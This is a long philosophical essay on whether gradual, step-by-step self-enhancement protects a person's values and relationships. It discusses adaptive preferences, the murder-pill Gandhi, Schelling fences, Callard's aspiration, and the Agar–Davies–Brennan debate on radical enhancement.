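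One might expect adaptive preferences to rule out going round in circles, but on their own they don't. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with just three options:

| What the person is used to | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Suppose someone who is used to A moves to B and is glad she did. Once she is used to B, she moves to C, and once she is used to C, she moves back to A. She approves of every step and, judging by her new tastes, never regrets one. Yet she ends up where she began, and three dollars poorer if she paid a dollar for each move.

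Von Weizsäcker proves that adaptive preferences rule out circles under three further conditions. First, preferences must be continuous, so that tiny changes in the goods or the person's tastes don't reverse a definite preference. Second, people must always prefer more of everything. Third, preferences must meet a condition called regularity, which limits how differently two sets of tastes can rank the same goods. If two indifference curves through one basket belong to different tastes, they must either coincide or meet only at that basket. With more than two goods, he needs a stronger version of regularity, under which a person who can improve her situation by a detour can also improve it by a more direct route.

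The full proof is long, but he gives a short one for the case where satisfaction can be measured and compared across different tastes. Write *U*(*x* | *y*) for how good situation *x* is by the tastes of someone used to *y*, and assume that people get the most out of a situation once they are used to it. For a sequence from *x*₀ to *x*₁ to *x*₂:

*U*(*x*₀ | *x*₀) < *U*(*x*₁ | *x*₀) ≤ *U*(*x*₁ | *x*₁) < *U*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) ≤ *U*(*x*₂ | *x*₂)

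The strict inequalities hold because she approves each move, and the others hold because she adapts to it. So her satisfaction with her situation, judged by her current tastes, rises with every move. She can't get back to *x*₀, because she would have to be more satisfied there than when she started, with the same tastes and goods. According to von Weizsäcker's *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), improving sequences never circle if and only if preferences are adaptive.

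None of this guarantees a good end. Gandhi adapts very well, since each pill makes him more comfortable with having taken it. His sequence runs from pacifism to murder without circling back, and his satisfaction with himself may rise at every step.

Von Weizsäcker shows that if approved steps never lead in a circle, and what people finally settle on doesn't depend on their initial tastes, there is a fixed scale on which situation B scores higher than situation A exactly when approved steps lead from A to B. This is not a scale of value, though he suggests that B might in a certain sense be superior if a person would refuse to jump there from A, but could get there by small approved steps and couldn't get back in the same way. By that standard, a murderer with $100 million could be superior to Gandhi. The direction of the steps also depends on which pills the benefactor pays people to take.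 If the same benefactor had offered money for pills that restored Gandhi's reluctance to murder, a Gandhi who was indifferent to murder would presumably have taken those.

The argument works only if a series of steps is worth having whenever each step was an improvement when the person took it. Von Weizsäcker assumes this. His Improvement Axiom holds that people would choose an improving sequence over staying where they are, even knowing that their tastes will change along the way. He considers this a weak assumption that fits everyday life, and it probably does fit choices about flats and restaurants. But the original Gandhi would refuse such a sequence if he could see where it led, and so might anyone else who cares about her values for more than the satisfaction they bring her.

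A series of small approved steps can also stop too early. Von Weizsäcker describes a person who has settled into a way of spending her income from which every small change looks worse, although a quite different way would score higher on his scale. She could reach it by improving steps, but only if she spent more than she earned at the start. He suspects this is common and happens to countries too. Britain, Germany and Switzerland finance health care in different ways, and he thinks each country is strongly attached to its own system, even if one of the others is better. A gradualist who waits for a small step she likes could get stuck in the same way.

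### Schild's ladder

Even if no stage lowers its standards, and a person is as faithful as possible to her values at every step, there could still be no single outcome she ought to reach. *Schild's Ladder*, a science fiction novel (Egan, 2002), illustrates this with geometry. A boy who can expect to live more or less for ever fears he will gradually turn into someone else. His father answers by showing him how to carry an arrow across a globe. You copy the arrow a short distance along your path, keeping it parallel to the original in the only way the surface allows. Then you copy the copy, and continue until you arrive. Physicists call this method Schild's ladder.

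The father then draws a second path between the same two points and asks the boy to try again. This time the arrow ends up pointing in a different direction. The boy thinks he has made a mistake, but his father says he hasn't. There is always a way to carry the arrow forward, but the result depends on the path.

The difference can be large. If you carry a north-pointing arrow a quarter of the way round the equator to the east, it still points north. If you instead carry it up to the North Pole and then down to the same destination, it arrives pointing east. On a sphere of radius *R*, the angle between the two final directions, in radians, is the area enclosed by the routes divided by *R*². Here the routes enclose an eighth of the globe, so the angle is a right angle.

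Shorter steps make each copy more accurate, but no matter how short they are, one arrow still ends up pointing north and the other east. If values are like the arrows, smaller steps protect a person from carelessness but not from path dependence.

Suppose one version of a woman enhances her mathematical ability first and her sympathy for other people a century later, and another version does the reverse. Both choose honestly at every step and finish with the same abilities. The one who began with mathematics might have come to treat morality as calculation, while the other might have come to distrust that approach. Neither has betrayed the original woman, so she could not tell by checking the steps which was her true successor.

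A geometrical picture can't show that minds work like this. Perhaps a person's values would come out the same whatever the order, as an arrow's direction does on a flat sheet of paper. But Bostrom's posthuman advises people to become wiser before they enhance their happiness, which presupposes that order matters. Path dependence is not obviously a misfortune. The boy's father offers it as part of the consolation: you can make an honest choice every day about who to become, so long as you don't expect everyone else's compass to agree with yours. But path dependence does undermine the idea of testing a change by whether the person's enhanced self would approve, because there may be several possible enhanced selves, and they may disagree.

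### Limits and look-back tests

If approval by the latest stage isn't enough, a gradualist can add a further requirement. The table shows where some rules would stop Gandhi, assuming that each successive Gandhi takes as many pills as the rule permits. It also shows how the rules would apply to a woman who might come to love a kind of music that she now hears only as noise.

| Rule | Gandhi stops at | The new music |
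|---|---|---|
| The latest stage approves | 0 | She can come to love it |
| The latest stage approves and understands the next one | 0 | She must understand it first |
| The latest stage approves, within a limit fixed at the start | 95 | Depends on what the limit covers |
| The original person approves | 95 | The original can block it |
| All earlier stages approve | 95 | Any of them can block it |

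Alexander's own solution is to fix a limit at the start. He calls it a Schelling fence, an arbitrary point that takes on special importance as a dividing line. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he doubted his own word, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, to be destroyed if he ever took a sixth. He needs the friend because after five pills he will want to move the fence from 95 to 90, and he will be as sincere about the new limit as he was about the first.

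Another kind of limit would let each stage accept only half the drop that the previous stage accepted. The total would then be 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, which never exceeds ten points. But a Gandhi who minds murder less has no reason of his own to accept smaller drops, so someone would have to enforce this rule too. Enforcement is harder if the changes are enhancements, because the friend would have to resist someone who was becoming much cleverer than him. The person who sets the limit also knows less than any of the people who will later be bound by it.

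*Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking*, a 2019 post, recommends fences for commitments to other people and for values that are hard to measure or slow to give useful feedback. A father who leaves work on time to collect his children may lose very little by staying late once, but the habit of family dinners depends on his not making that calculation every evening. The post advises against fences where circumstances change quickly, or where the limit applies to a measured result rather than something the person directly controls. Gandhi's rule avoids the second problem because it limits the number of pills he takes, which he can count and control. A rule requiring him to keep scoring 95 on a test of pacifism would give later Gandhis a reason to learn how to pass the test.

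One reader of the 2019 post objects that a fence holds someone to the position her current values support but doesn't strengthen those values. If her values change anyway, she still has to behave as her earlier self wished, which makes her miserable and preserves nothing she cares about. Worse, she may think she has dealt with value drift and stop looking for something that works. Another reader replies that people do strengthen a value by acting on it repeatedly, and weaken it by making exceptions. The first reader concedes that this probably happens, but thinks the conflict between the rule and what the person now wants is the larger effect. The first reader also accepts that the balance would be different if preventing drift mattered far more than sparing people this conflict.

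The objection has less force against Gandhi's fence than against most others, because his fence limits the pills that change his values. A woman who promised to dine with her husband every Friday for four hundred years would be limiting only her conduct. Her upgrades could still make him dull to her, and she might end up keeping the promise only out of obligation. Fences are therefore more useful on whatever causes the drift than on the behaviour she hopes will survive it. Even if she limited her upgrades, she could still change in ordinary ways between them.

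Asking the original person to approve each stage requires no number fixed in advance. She can judge each proposal on its merits and consider things that a simple limit would miss, but she may lack the understanding to do this well. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, mentions that he once longed to play in sandboxes and, a little later, to drive fast cars. If the boy in the sandbox had been able to veto every later change in what he cared about, he might never have come to care about philosophy. There is also no obvious reason to choose one stage as the original. A woman who starts enhancing herself at 60 has already changed a great deal since she was 20, and her selves at those two ages might not approve the same things.

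In Gandhi's case, requiring approval from all earlier stages gives the same result as requiring it only from the original, because the original is the strictest of them. The two rules can give different results when a later stage acquires something worth protecting. Suppose the original woman is indifferent to music, the woman at stage 3 loves it, and an upgrade at stage 8 would make her indifferent again. The woman at stage 3 would object, although the original would not. Giving each stage a veto therefore protects what she gains as well as what she started with. But each new stage also adds a possible objector, so dividing the same change into more steps makes it harder to complete. And unless she keeps saved copies of herself, most of the people whose consent she needs will no longer be there to ask, so somebody will have to guess what they would have said.

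Requiring each stage to understand the next would not have saved Gandhi. At 95 he understands what being at 90 will be like, and the self-torturer can try every setting on the dial before he decides. This requirement protects a person from being deceived or surprised, and it limits how big a step she can take, because she can't understand a mind too far beyond her own. But it doesn't stop a drift that she sees and doesn't mind. If the original woman also had to understand the last stage, she could never become posthuman, since nobody at stage 0 can follow a posthuman's thoughts.

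A compromise might be to compare each new stage with one several steps back. Suppose every Gandhi has to stay within five points of each of the ten stages before him. He can then drop five points only once every ten steps, so he needs nearly two hundred steps to reach 0 instead of twenty. That gives him more time to reconsider, but he can still drift any distance if he goes on long enough, because the standard moves with him. Fixing the standard at the start would prevent this, but it would also limit how far the woman could grow. A rule about how far a person has moved treats Gandhi's loss of pacifism and the woman's discovery of music alike, because it measures the size of a change and not whether the change is for the better.

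### Approving what you only partly understand

To tell growth from corruption, a person would have to judge values she doesn't yet hold. The book Katsafanas was reviewing, by the philosopher Agnes Callard, is about how people come to care about new things. In one of its chapters, *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), Callard argues that endorsement can't explain how this happens. Somebody considering a new value can judge it only by her present values. If it serves something she already cares about, she is working out a consequence of her old values and hasn't acquired a new one. If it doesn't, she has no reason to adopt it, and if she comes to hold it anyway, that will be luck or somebody else's doing. Callard adapts this dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson.

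The endorsement chain has a serious problem. If a person at each stage judges strictly by the values she already holds, her basic values either never change or change as a side effect of steps she approved for other reasons. Gandhi loses his pacifism in the second way.

Callard thinks there is a third possibility, which she calls aspiration. People often have an inkling of a value before they fully grasp it. Someone who happens to live in Osaka might eat a few extraordinary meals and sense that there is more to them than he can yet appreciate. If he goes on to develop a serious passion for food, the chance that put him there explains only how it began. The rest takes years of effort, without his knowing exactly what he will get. His later self sets the standard he is trying to meet, and Callard therefore describes the earlier self as borrowing authority from the later one rather than lending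 it.

Callard illustrates this with Neurath's boat, which its sailors have to rebuild at sea. People usually take the image to mean that nobody can step outside her own values to examine them, and Callard agrees. But by replacing planks with different ones, the sailors could gradually turn a rowing boat into a warship, or even an aeroplane, without going ashore. In the same way, she thinks, a person who always works from within her current outlook can arrive at one that is really new.

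Callard holds that an aspirant acts on a special kind of reason, based both on what appeals to her now and on what she will appreciate later. In *Proleptic Reasons*, another chapter of the book, Callard describes her as aware of a defect in her appreciation and wanting to correct it. Katsafanas explains the idea with two students in a music class. Brad wants only a good grade and would be content to get one without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants a good grade too, and sometimes has to bribe herself with chocolate to finish a symphony. But she already has some sense that music is worth caring about, and she would turn down any shortcut that left her unable to appreciate it.

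Gandhi is like Brad. He takes the pills for the million dollars and sees nothing attractive in caring less about murder. He would keep his pacifism if he could still have the money. The woman who becomes better at mathematics and loses interest in her husband is in the same position, since she never looked forward to finding him dull. This suggests that a gradualist could ask at each step whether the person wants the new values for what she has glimpsed in them or is only accepting them to get something else. Neither the size of the change nor her approval of it would answer that question. If she is only accepting the new values, she would do well to look for an upgrade that doesn't have that side effect.

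Asking the question won't reveal every bad change. A recruit to a cult may also have an inkling of something wonderful and work for years to see what the older members see. Callard accepts that an aspirant gives up things she knows to be good for something that may not be. If her later self sets the standard, that self's satisfaction can look like proof that she was right. Whether it is proof depends on how much authority later selves have over earlier ones.

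Katsafanas doubts that aspiration requires a special kind of reason. He used to hate running but wanted to enjoy it, because it got him outdoors and cleared his mind. As he got fitter, it became less unpleasant and he noticed new things to like about it, until he loved running for its own sake. He thinks ordinary reasons explain every stage, given that the balance between them changed. He also points out that people often act intentionally without fully understanding their goals. A music student can say that music seems valuable to her and that people she respects love it, and that is a good enough reason to take the class. If he is right, gradualists can't rely on Callard's theory, but they can keep the claim they need, that a person can reasonably approve a step towards something she only partly understands.

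Either account makes it reasonable to approve a step without making it reasonable to approve the whole journey. The woman at stage 0 may have an inkling of what she will care about at stage 1, and the woman at stage 1 may have an inkling of stage 2. But inklings, like approvals, are not transitive, and the woman at stage 0 has no inkling of the values at the last stage. She can still commit herself to a way of choosing and hope that her successors keep to it.

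Aspiration also gives gradualists a reason to leave time around each step. Thomason's review of *Aspiration* discusses Callard's view that people come to the decision to have children gradually. They imagine being parents, spend time with other people's children, and change their minds more than once, so the moment of decision is only one point in a much longer change. A woman could prepare for an upgrade in the same way, perhaps for decades, even if the upgrade itself took one night.

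Would-be parents, however, can watch other parents. Katsafanas observes that all of Callard's aspirants can learn from people who already hold the value they aspire to, and that she doesn't seem to consider anyone who aspires to value something that nobody else does. The first person to enhance herself beyond the human range would be in that situation. Those who followed could at least ask her about it. They shouldn't give much weight to her saying she was glad, because a Gandhi at 90 would be glad too. They would have to ask what she now saw in it, and if she was only slightly ahead of them, they might understand part of the answer.

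## Is a gradual loss any less of a loss?

A woman could enhance herself over four centuries, survive and approve of every step, and still end up indifferent to everything she loved at the start. Nicholas Agar (2013) argues in *Truly Human Enhancement* that this prospect gives most people good reason to stay roughly as they are. His argument rests on what a person would lose by becoming radically enhanced, and she might lose just as much by changing gradually.

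### What Agar thinks people would lose

In a 2014 post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), part of a series on the book, Danaher explains that Agar is concerned with both numerical identity and evaluative identity, meaning whatever makes your continued existence meaningful or worthwhile. A woman who lost only her evaluative identity would still be alive, but she might have little reason beforehand to look forward to that life.

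Agar thinks that enhancement could damage this kind of identity through memory. To remember an event, a person has to rebuild it from an outline, using her current knowledge and interests. Ronald Reagan reportedly forgot in his final years that he had been president. Agar suspects that Reagan's brain still held the outlines, but that Alzheimer's disease had taken away the background knowledge he needed to fill them in. A radically enhanced person would have the knowledge but might lack the interest. Danaher had cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote the post, and he imagines an enhanced version of himself who finds the ride too trivial to remember.

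A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this speculative psychology, and points out that enhancement might strengthen the links between old memories instead. But better recall would solve only part of the problem, because a woman could remember every minute of her wedding and still be unmoved by it.

In the letter to Danaher, Agar argues that much of what people love depends on human-level capacities. For example, we care about Jane Austen's novels because of what we learn from them about human beings. The book makes a similar point with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with that power on a chip in her brain would win more games, but she would miss the experience of developing her talent over years.

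The reviewer replies that people brilliant enough to be bored by our problems would find harder ones. Agar could accept this, because his argument doesn't depend on enhanced people being bored or unhappy. He models it on the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping humans. The "pod people" keep their victims' memories but feel no love or ambition, and are glad to be rid of both. Agar thinks it would be a mistake for a human to become a pod person, even if she knew she would be pleased afterwards, though he doesn't think being one is objectively bad.

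Agar concludes that people should judge a radical enhancement by the values they have now, not by the values it would give them. Otherwise any transformation could be justified, so long as it left people content with the result.

### Whose present values?

In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies (2017) compares Agar's position with that of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought we have some reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with a better one. Someone who destroyed a beautiful statue to make a slightly more beautiful one would be missing part of what it means to value a statue. People feel this most strongly about each other, as when a man who loves his wife doesn't look for someone who could provide companionship more efficiently.

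Agar presents the values at stake as human ones, but Davies thinks the argument works better if it leaves out species and rests on how much a value matters to the person who holds it. A young radical might dread growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. She has a reason to resist becoming one, even though ruthless capitalists are human.

This makes the argument easier to accept, but it also means the answer will vary from person to person. Somebody who dislikes who she is, or who cares more about understanding the universe than about any friendship, could apply Agar's test and decide to go ahead. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, adds that most people's present values include some openness to having those values change. They have children or train as doctors knowing that they will come to care about different things. Judging by present values would rule out enhancement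 only if people valued keeping those values, and many don't.

Davies therefore treats the likely loss as a reason against radical enhancement, but one that other reasons could outweigh. These reasons are awkward to weigh because the greatest benefits will tend to come with the greatest losses. Agar claims only that radical enhancement would be imprudent for the vast majority of us, which is partly a claim about what most people care about.

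### Danaher's question and Agar's reply

In *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), Danaher asks why a person couldn't become posthuman in closely linked stages. He thinks Agar has in mind an abrupt change, such as uploading a whole mind to a computer. Someone who changed slowly would end up as a very different being, but so does every fertilised egg that becomes an infant and then an adult.

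Agar replied within a week. He agrees that an abrupt change is in some way more frightening. But although becoming demented overnight would be terrifying, nobody concludes that slow dementia is acceptable. If dementia is undesirable, he argues, we should try to prevent it whether it develops quickly or slowly.

The reply has two parts, and the dementia example supports only one of them:

- If an outcome is bad enough to avoid when it comes suddenly, it doesn't become good by coming slowly.
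- Radical enhancement is an outcome of that kind.

Dementia shows that the first claim is right. It also shows that strong links between neighbouring stages are not enough to make a change acceptable, since a patient may be almost the same as she was the day before. But it doesn't support the second claim. Dementia destroys memory and understanding and adds nothing, so it is a loss by the standards the patient held before her illness, and by those of her family and doctors. Enhancement would add a great deal, including things that many people already want.

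More distinguishes changes that only take away from changes that add or alter. In *The Diachronic Self*, chapter 4, he argues that the two are not equally undesirable, even when they break equally many links with the earlier self. In a decline, people lose characteristics they value, while in an improvement they willingly exchange them for ones they value more. He thinks most of us would rather develop, and gradually lose some of our links with the past, than stay exactly as we are. Agar therefore needs an example in which the person gains something, is satisfied with the result, and still had good reason to avoid the change.

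Davies gives the example of a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. Over the years they grow apart, until their marriage is an arrangement for impressing voters. They have no regrets, since they now think their early love was naive. Davies thinks that if they could have foreseen this, they would have had strong reasons to resist it at the beginning. Agar's point is much more persuasive in this form. The politicians have become more successful and perhaps wiser about the world, and each day's change was tiny, but the result is terrible by the standards of the couple who fell in love.

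An anonymous reviewer of Davies's paper suggested that such losses seem bad because they are sudden, since we don't feel the same regret when lovers drift apart over several years. Davies replies that this confuses the speed of a change with its size. People who drift apart usually still think that the relationship meant something. If they came to find it completely meaningless, that would be tragic however long it took.

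Going slowly can still reduce the loss. Suppose the woman's love for her husband fades evenly from its present strength to nothing over four hundred years. During that time she has the equivalent of two hundred years of marriage at her present level of love, whereas an overnight upgrade would have left her with none. But she would have had four hundred if her love had not faded, and she no longer loves him at the end whether the change is slow or fast.

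Agar's reply also assumes that the slow and fast routes lead to the same place, which they might not. A woman who still loves her husband after each small step has a chance to notice that she is listening to him less, and to choose her next upgrade accordingly. Agar seems to allow for this. Davies points out that in an earlier book, *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar speaks somewhat approvingly of moving more slowly towards the goals of radical enhancement, so that people could still relate to their former selves, their children and their fellow citizens. If a gradual route did preserve those ties, much of Agar's objection to it would disappear.

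Danaher also objects that Agar compares enhancement with a flourishing adult life, when the real alternative may be death. An unenhanced woman would be dead for most of the four centuries. Agar accepts that it can be reasonable to risk death to avoid a greater risk of death, as when someone jumps from a car heading for a cliff. But he thinks it would still be reasonable to prefer surviving as a moderately enhanced version of oneself, and he says that this argument gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension. A woman who could live for four hundred years without becoming vastly cleverer could put off death without giving up Austen.

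### Growing up without end

Gradualists often compare becoming posthuman with growing up. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord use the comparison to test whether opposition to enhancement is only a bias towards the status quo. Children lose interest in hide-and-seek and climbing trees, yet most adults are glad to have grown up. Why should a second transition of the same kind be bad?

Agar admits that there is something a bit tragic about growing up, and doesn't think a child should take a pill that would keep him a child for ever. But he thinks a second transition would be different. It would probably be more disruptive, because children acquire abilities slowly through practice, whereas an implant could replace the parts of the brain responsible for mathematics. More importantly, he thinks childhood and adulthood play different roles in a life. An adult has the capacities to make final and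 decisive plans, and nobody has higher authority over her basic values and interests. A child is preparing for that stage, so his plans lack authority. Responsible parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however good his reasons sound, because the adult he will become might reject the choice and would be better informed.

Agar infers that an adult who expects radical enhancement is in the child's position and should judge her present choices by what her future self would know. Her marriage and her passion for Austen might then count as worthless, or as valuable only if they served that future self's purposes. An adult who doesn't expect enhancement has no such obligation, and can ignore what an imaginary superior judge would think of her husband.

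This seems to conflict with Agar's advice to judge by present values, but both can hold if they apply to different decisions. The woman uses her present values to decide whether to enhance herself at all. If she decides to do it, she gives up some of her authority over everything else, so the loss from radical enhancement would begin before the first operation.

Danaher objects that Agar comes close to defining adulthood as the stage after which no further change of values is desirable, which would settle the debate by definition. He also doubts that one period of a person's life generally has authority over another. Doctors face this problem when a patient's earlier written instructions conflict with what she now seems to want. Agar answers that authority comes from rational capacities, which a person can have without always using them well.

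That answer leaves open whether adulthood requires a certain level of capacity or more capacity than one's other selves. If it requires a certain level, a competent adult already has it, and expecting to become cleverer doesn't make her a child again. If it depends on a comparison, a woman of thirty who expects to be much wiser at fifty is already partly a child. Agar would presumably say that the difference between thirty and fifty is too small to matter, but a gradualist can say the same about each step of enhancement.

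But small steps add up, so a child of eight who doesn't defer to himself at nine still has to consider the adult he will be at thirty. In the earlier example, a mind that grows by 1 per cent a step takes 695 steps to grow a thousandfold. Suppose a person takes one step a year, and that any later self with at least twice her present capacity has an adult's authority over her. Her capacity doubles about every 70 years, so she is a child for roughly the first 625 years and an adult only for the last 70 or so. If she made the whole change overnight, she would be an adult the next morning.

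If Agar is right about authority, going slowly makes things worse by prolonging childhood. If the growth never stops, the childhood doesn't either. Every stage will be a child compared with some later stage, even if not compared with the next one. Agar calls this the tragedy of unending enhancement. The reason for taking one step would also be a reason for taking another, so nobody would ever reach a settled period in which her plans were final.

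The gradualist has a partial answer. Parents stop children from marrying because a marriage would bind the adult, but let them play hide-and-seek because it would not. Someone who will not reach her final form for six centuries could plan a career or write a novel without binding that later self. She would have to be more careful about having children, who might still be alive then.

She could also stop enhancing herself. Davies imagines an infinitely long beach that gets slightly better the further you walk. Anyone who insists on the best spot will walk for ever and never swim. Most people would choose a good spot, even knowing that the next one was a little better. Davies accepts that people may need some period of stability in what they value, but doesn't see why it has to come at the level of today's adults. Some people settle down early and others late, and both can be happy. If Davies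 is right, the danger of perpetual childhood is a reason to choose a stopping point, but not a reason to stop before the first radical enhancement.

### Changing who makes the journey

Brennan's "weak transhumanism" avoids both the lost loves and the second childhood by spreading the change over many people. He finds Agar's arguments compelling but thinks Agar assumes in all of them that an unenhanced adult becomes radically enhanced. Brennan distinguishes radical enhancement, which is measured against today's humans, from "radically enhancing effects", which are measured against what a particular person was like before. He thinks Agar's arguments count only against radically enhancing effects.

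In the society he imagines, each moderate enhancement leaves people's values and identities intact, and the new level of ability becomes normal before a later generation enhances itself further.

There is an obvious difficulty. If each child were born unenhanced, members of a late generation would need all the earlier enhancements as well as the new one, and the total would be radical for them. Brennan therefore adds three conditions:

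- any new enhancement must have only moderate effects compared with the person's own baseline;
- the baseline is what the person is like at the age of two or later;
- some enhancements must come before birth or in early childhood.

He chooses age two because a child that young has only a very basic sense of self and cannot yet value human feats or science the way that concerns Agar. She also has few memories to lose, since people on average remember nothing from before their third birthday.

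Suppose that each generation adds 20 per cent to mental capacity, and that children receive all the earlier gains by the age of two and the newest one later. An unenhanced adult scores 1.

| Generation | Adult capacity the child is on course for at two | Capacity after the newest enhancement | Gain after the age of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 20% |
| 5 | 2.07 | 2.49 | 20% |
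| 10 | 5.16 | 6.19 | 20% |

By the tenth generation, people have six times our capacity, but nobody has gained more than 20 per cent since she was old enough to care about anything. Each person is safe because no one undergoes the whole change. The woman who wanted to spend four centuries becoming posthuman gets one moderate improvement, and other people get the rest. Brennan admits that many transhumanists will find this disappointing, since they probably won't live to benefit.

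Agar had already conceded much of what Brennan needs. Danaher had asked about children genetically designed to be posthuman from the start, and Agar agreed that children born into a posthuman society would not face the problem of outgrowing themselves. He said that being a posthuman or a chimpanzee is not objectively inferior, but that his own values make it imprudent for him to become either.

However, the early start protects the individual, not the small steps. Brennan's three conditions would allow doctors to give an embryo the whole sixfold gain in a single generation, because its baseline at age two would already include the gain. The small steps between generations must therefore protect something else, possibly family life. Agar thinks some parents would find it hard to have a worthwhile relationship with children who were far beyond them, and mentions John Wyndham's novel *The Midwich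 Cuckoos*, in which human parents fail to relate to such children. A child who is 20 per cent ahead of her mother is much less likely to despise her as primitive.

Starting early also has a drawback, because in Brennan's scheme, unlike in an endorsement chain, parents choose most of a person's enhancements before she can object. Societies get a say at each stage, but one generation's vote does not amount to informed consent by the children who live with the result.

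Brennan considers whether even moderate changes could disturb a person's sense of who she is. Some evidence that they could comes from deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease and some other conditions with electrodes implanted in the brain. Some patients acquire new dispositions that feel unlike them, and they may wonder whether a feeling is theirs or the device's. Brennan replies that these patients wanted relief from their symptoms and hadn't expected their personalities to change, whereas people who seek enhancement would want the psychological changes and could prepare for them. He admits this is still theoretical. Wanting to be cleverer also doesn't prepare anyone for becoming less patient, so his reply works best for changes the person has chosen.

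### What humanity would lose

Even if the plan succeeds and nobody suffers the losses Agar describes, late generations might still be unable to connect with ours. Brennan considers the reply that posthumans would surely be interested in their own history, and compares their case with how we think about *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species that died out about 108,000 years ago. He thinks that even if we had evolved from it only a few centuries ago, our interest in it would be mostly biological, and we would still look to *Homo sapiens* for our culture and philosophy.

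He therefore concedes the loss, but says we can see it as part of progress, because humanity would have chosen it in pursuit of something better and could stop at any point. This repeats the endorsement chain with generations in place of stages, so the tenth generation's delight at no longer reading Austen doesn't show that we should be content with the result.

It is harder to say whether this is a loss to anyone. Agar's argument is about prudence, and in Brennan's scheme no individual stops loving Austen because of a radical upgrade, since her early readers love her until they die and later people never love her at all. Someone who thinks a loss must be a loss for a particular person could happily accept this, but someone who shares Cohen's wish to keep valuable things in existence would mind, even if everyone involved had a good life.

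Brennan also answers the objection that "radical" is too vague to be useful. The objection is a version of the ancient sorites paradox: if one grain of sand never turns a collection of grains into a heap, how can there be heaps? Similarly, if one moderate enhancement never makes anyone radically enhanced, how can a series of them do it? He replies that there are clear cases, such as telepathy or running at 100 miles an hour, even if no exact line separates them from the rest. He also lists four signs of a radical enhancement:

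- it gives someone an ability that no unenhanced human could have;
- it changes, or is likely to change, her moral status;
- it greatly changes how physically or mentally vulnerable she is;
- it leaves enhanced and unenhanced people unable to relate to one another.

Brennan thinks that only the first is necessary, and that it isn't sufficient. Someone who could jump ten feet straight up would beat the 5.4-foot record by more than any unenhanced human could, but there would be nothing especially radical about her.

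The fourth sign explains how moderate steps can add up to a radical change. Each generation may be able to relate to its neighbours while the first and the tenth cannot relate to each other at all. It also raises a problem for Agar, whose limit depends on what is currently possible for human beings. If "currently" moves forward as people improve, Agar has no objection to any of Brennan's steps. If it always means the present day, his limit is fixed, but he needs to explain why later people should respect it. His best explanation is that people beyond the limit would no longer care about what we care about, but those people are the least likely to be persuaded by that.

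Brennan's one firm limit is that society should not take a radically enhancing step, even if it is the only next step available. He makes an exception for people who have fallen behind a radically enhanced society and want to catch up. They could choose a radical change after careful assessment and with full consent, but he compares this to voluntary euthanasia, because their old selves might not survive it in any sense that matters.

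### Growing together

Most people would probably find losing each other the hardest loss to accept. *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job* (Agar and McDonald, 2017) argues that the threat to relationships gives almost all humans a compelling reason to reject too much enhancement. In the Bible, Job loses his children and later has others. However wonderful the new children are, they don't make up for the ones who died, and a posthuman's brilliant new friends might not make up for the old ones either. Because the objection is to the amount of enhancement, it applies to gradual enhancement as well as rapid enhancement.

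If a wife becomes radically enhanced and her husband does not, Agar expects the shared interests that hold them together to become too simple for her. Their relationship might come to resemble that of an adult and a child, which can be loving but is not a marriage. Davies thinks this is too pessimistic, because very clever people still enjoy food, sex, travel and conversation, and the wife could spend part of her time with her husband and the rest on things he couldn't follow. Some marriages keep their value even when one partner has dementia. But Davies adds that dementia gives the other partner a reason to stay as a carer, and that the gap in ability after a radical enhancement could be far wider than any couple has yet faced.

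The natural solution is for both partners to enhance themselves at the same pace. Agar thinks they would probably develop in different directions, but Davies sees no reason to expect this. A couple who share a love of music might both outgrow Bach and enjoy something more complex together. Davies also suggests that gradual change lets partners influence each other's development, an advantage Agar doesn't mention.

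A simple model shows how much difference this could make. In it, each partner's tastes are a point on a line that moves one unit a year in a random direction. After four hundred years of independent shifts, the typical gap between them is about 28 units. If they also close a tenth of the gap every year, by talking, compromising and trying what the other enjoys, it levels off at about 3 units. An overnight upgrade that made four hundred years' worth of changes would leave them about 28 units apart, with no chance to correct the drift as it happened.

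Going slowly can help a couple stay close, but that depends on how they live between steps. If they lay unconscious between operations, they would drift as far apart as if they had changed overnight. Staying close is also harder with more people, since a woman who wants to keep her husband, her sister and her three oldest friends needs all of them to want the same changes. Mr Bloggs's wife didn't want him to become posthuman, so offering to do it gradually would not solve his problem.

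Changing at the same pace also doesn't guarantee that the couple will keep what they had. Davies's politicians entered the same profession at the same time and changed at much the same pace. They stayed close enough to agree that their youthful love had been foolish.

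## Does growing slowly keep experience worth having?

Agar is concerned with what a woman would lose of her old life, but she also needs something worth doing in her new one. Gradualists hope that slow growth will provide it by giving her time to enjoy each level of ability before she outgrows it. Yudkowsky develops this idea in a series of essays on what he calls fun theory, the study of how much enjoyable and worthwhile experience a mind can have, and whether a mind that lived long enough would run out of it.

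### The 162,329th table leg

Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* (2008) starts with Peer, an upload in Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer has spent 67 years studying the human brain, written more than three hundred comic operas, and added new results to group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. He has now altered himself to find carving table legs fascinating. He has carved 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

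Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. He could see himself carving one table leg if it taught him something, but Peer learns nothing new from the latest leg. One commenter objects that Peer hasn't run out of better things to do. His exoself, the software that manages his mind, gives him new vocations at random, and woodwork happened to come up after mathematics. That seems the better reading of the novel, but it is still unclear whether a mind that has used up everything more interesting would have to end up like this.

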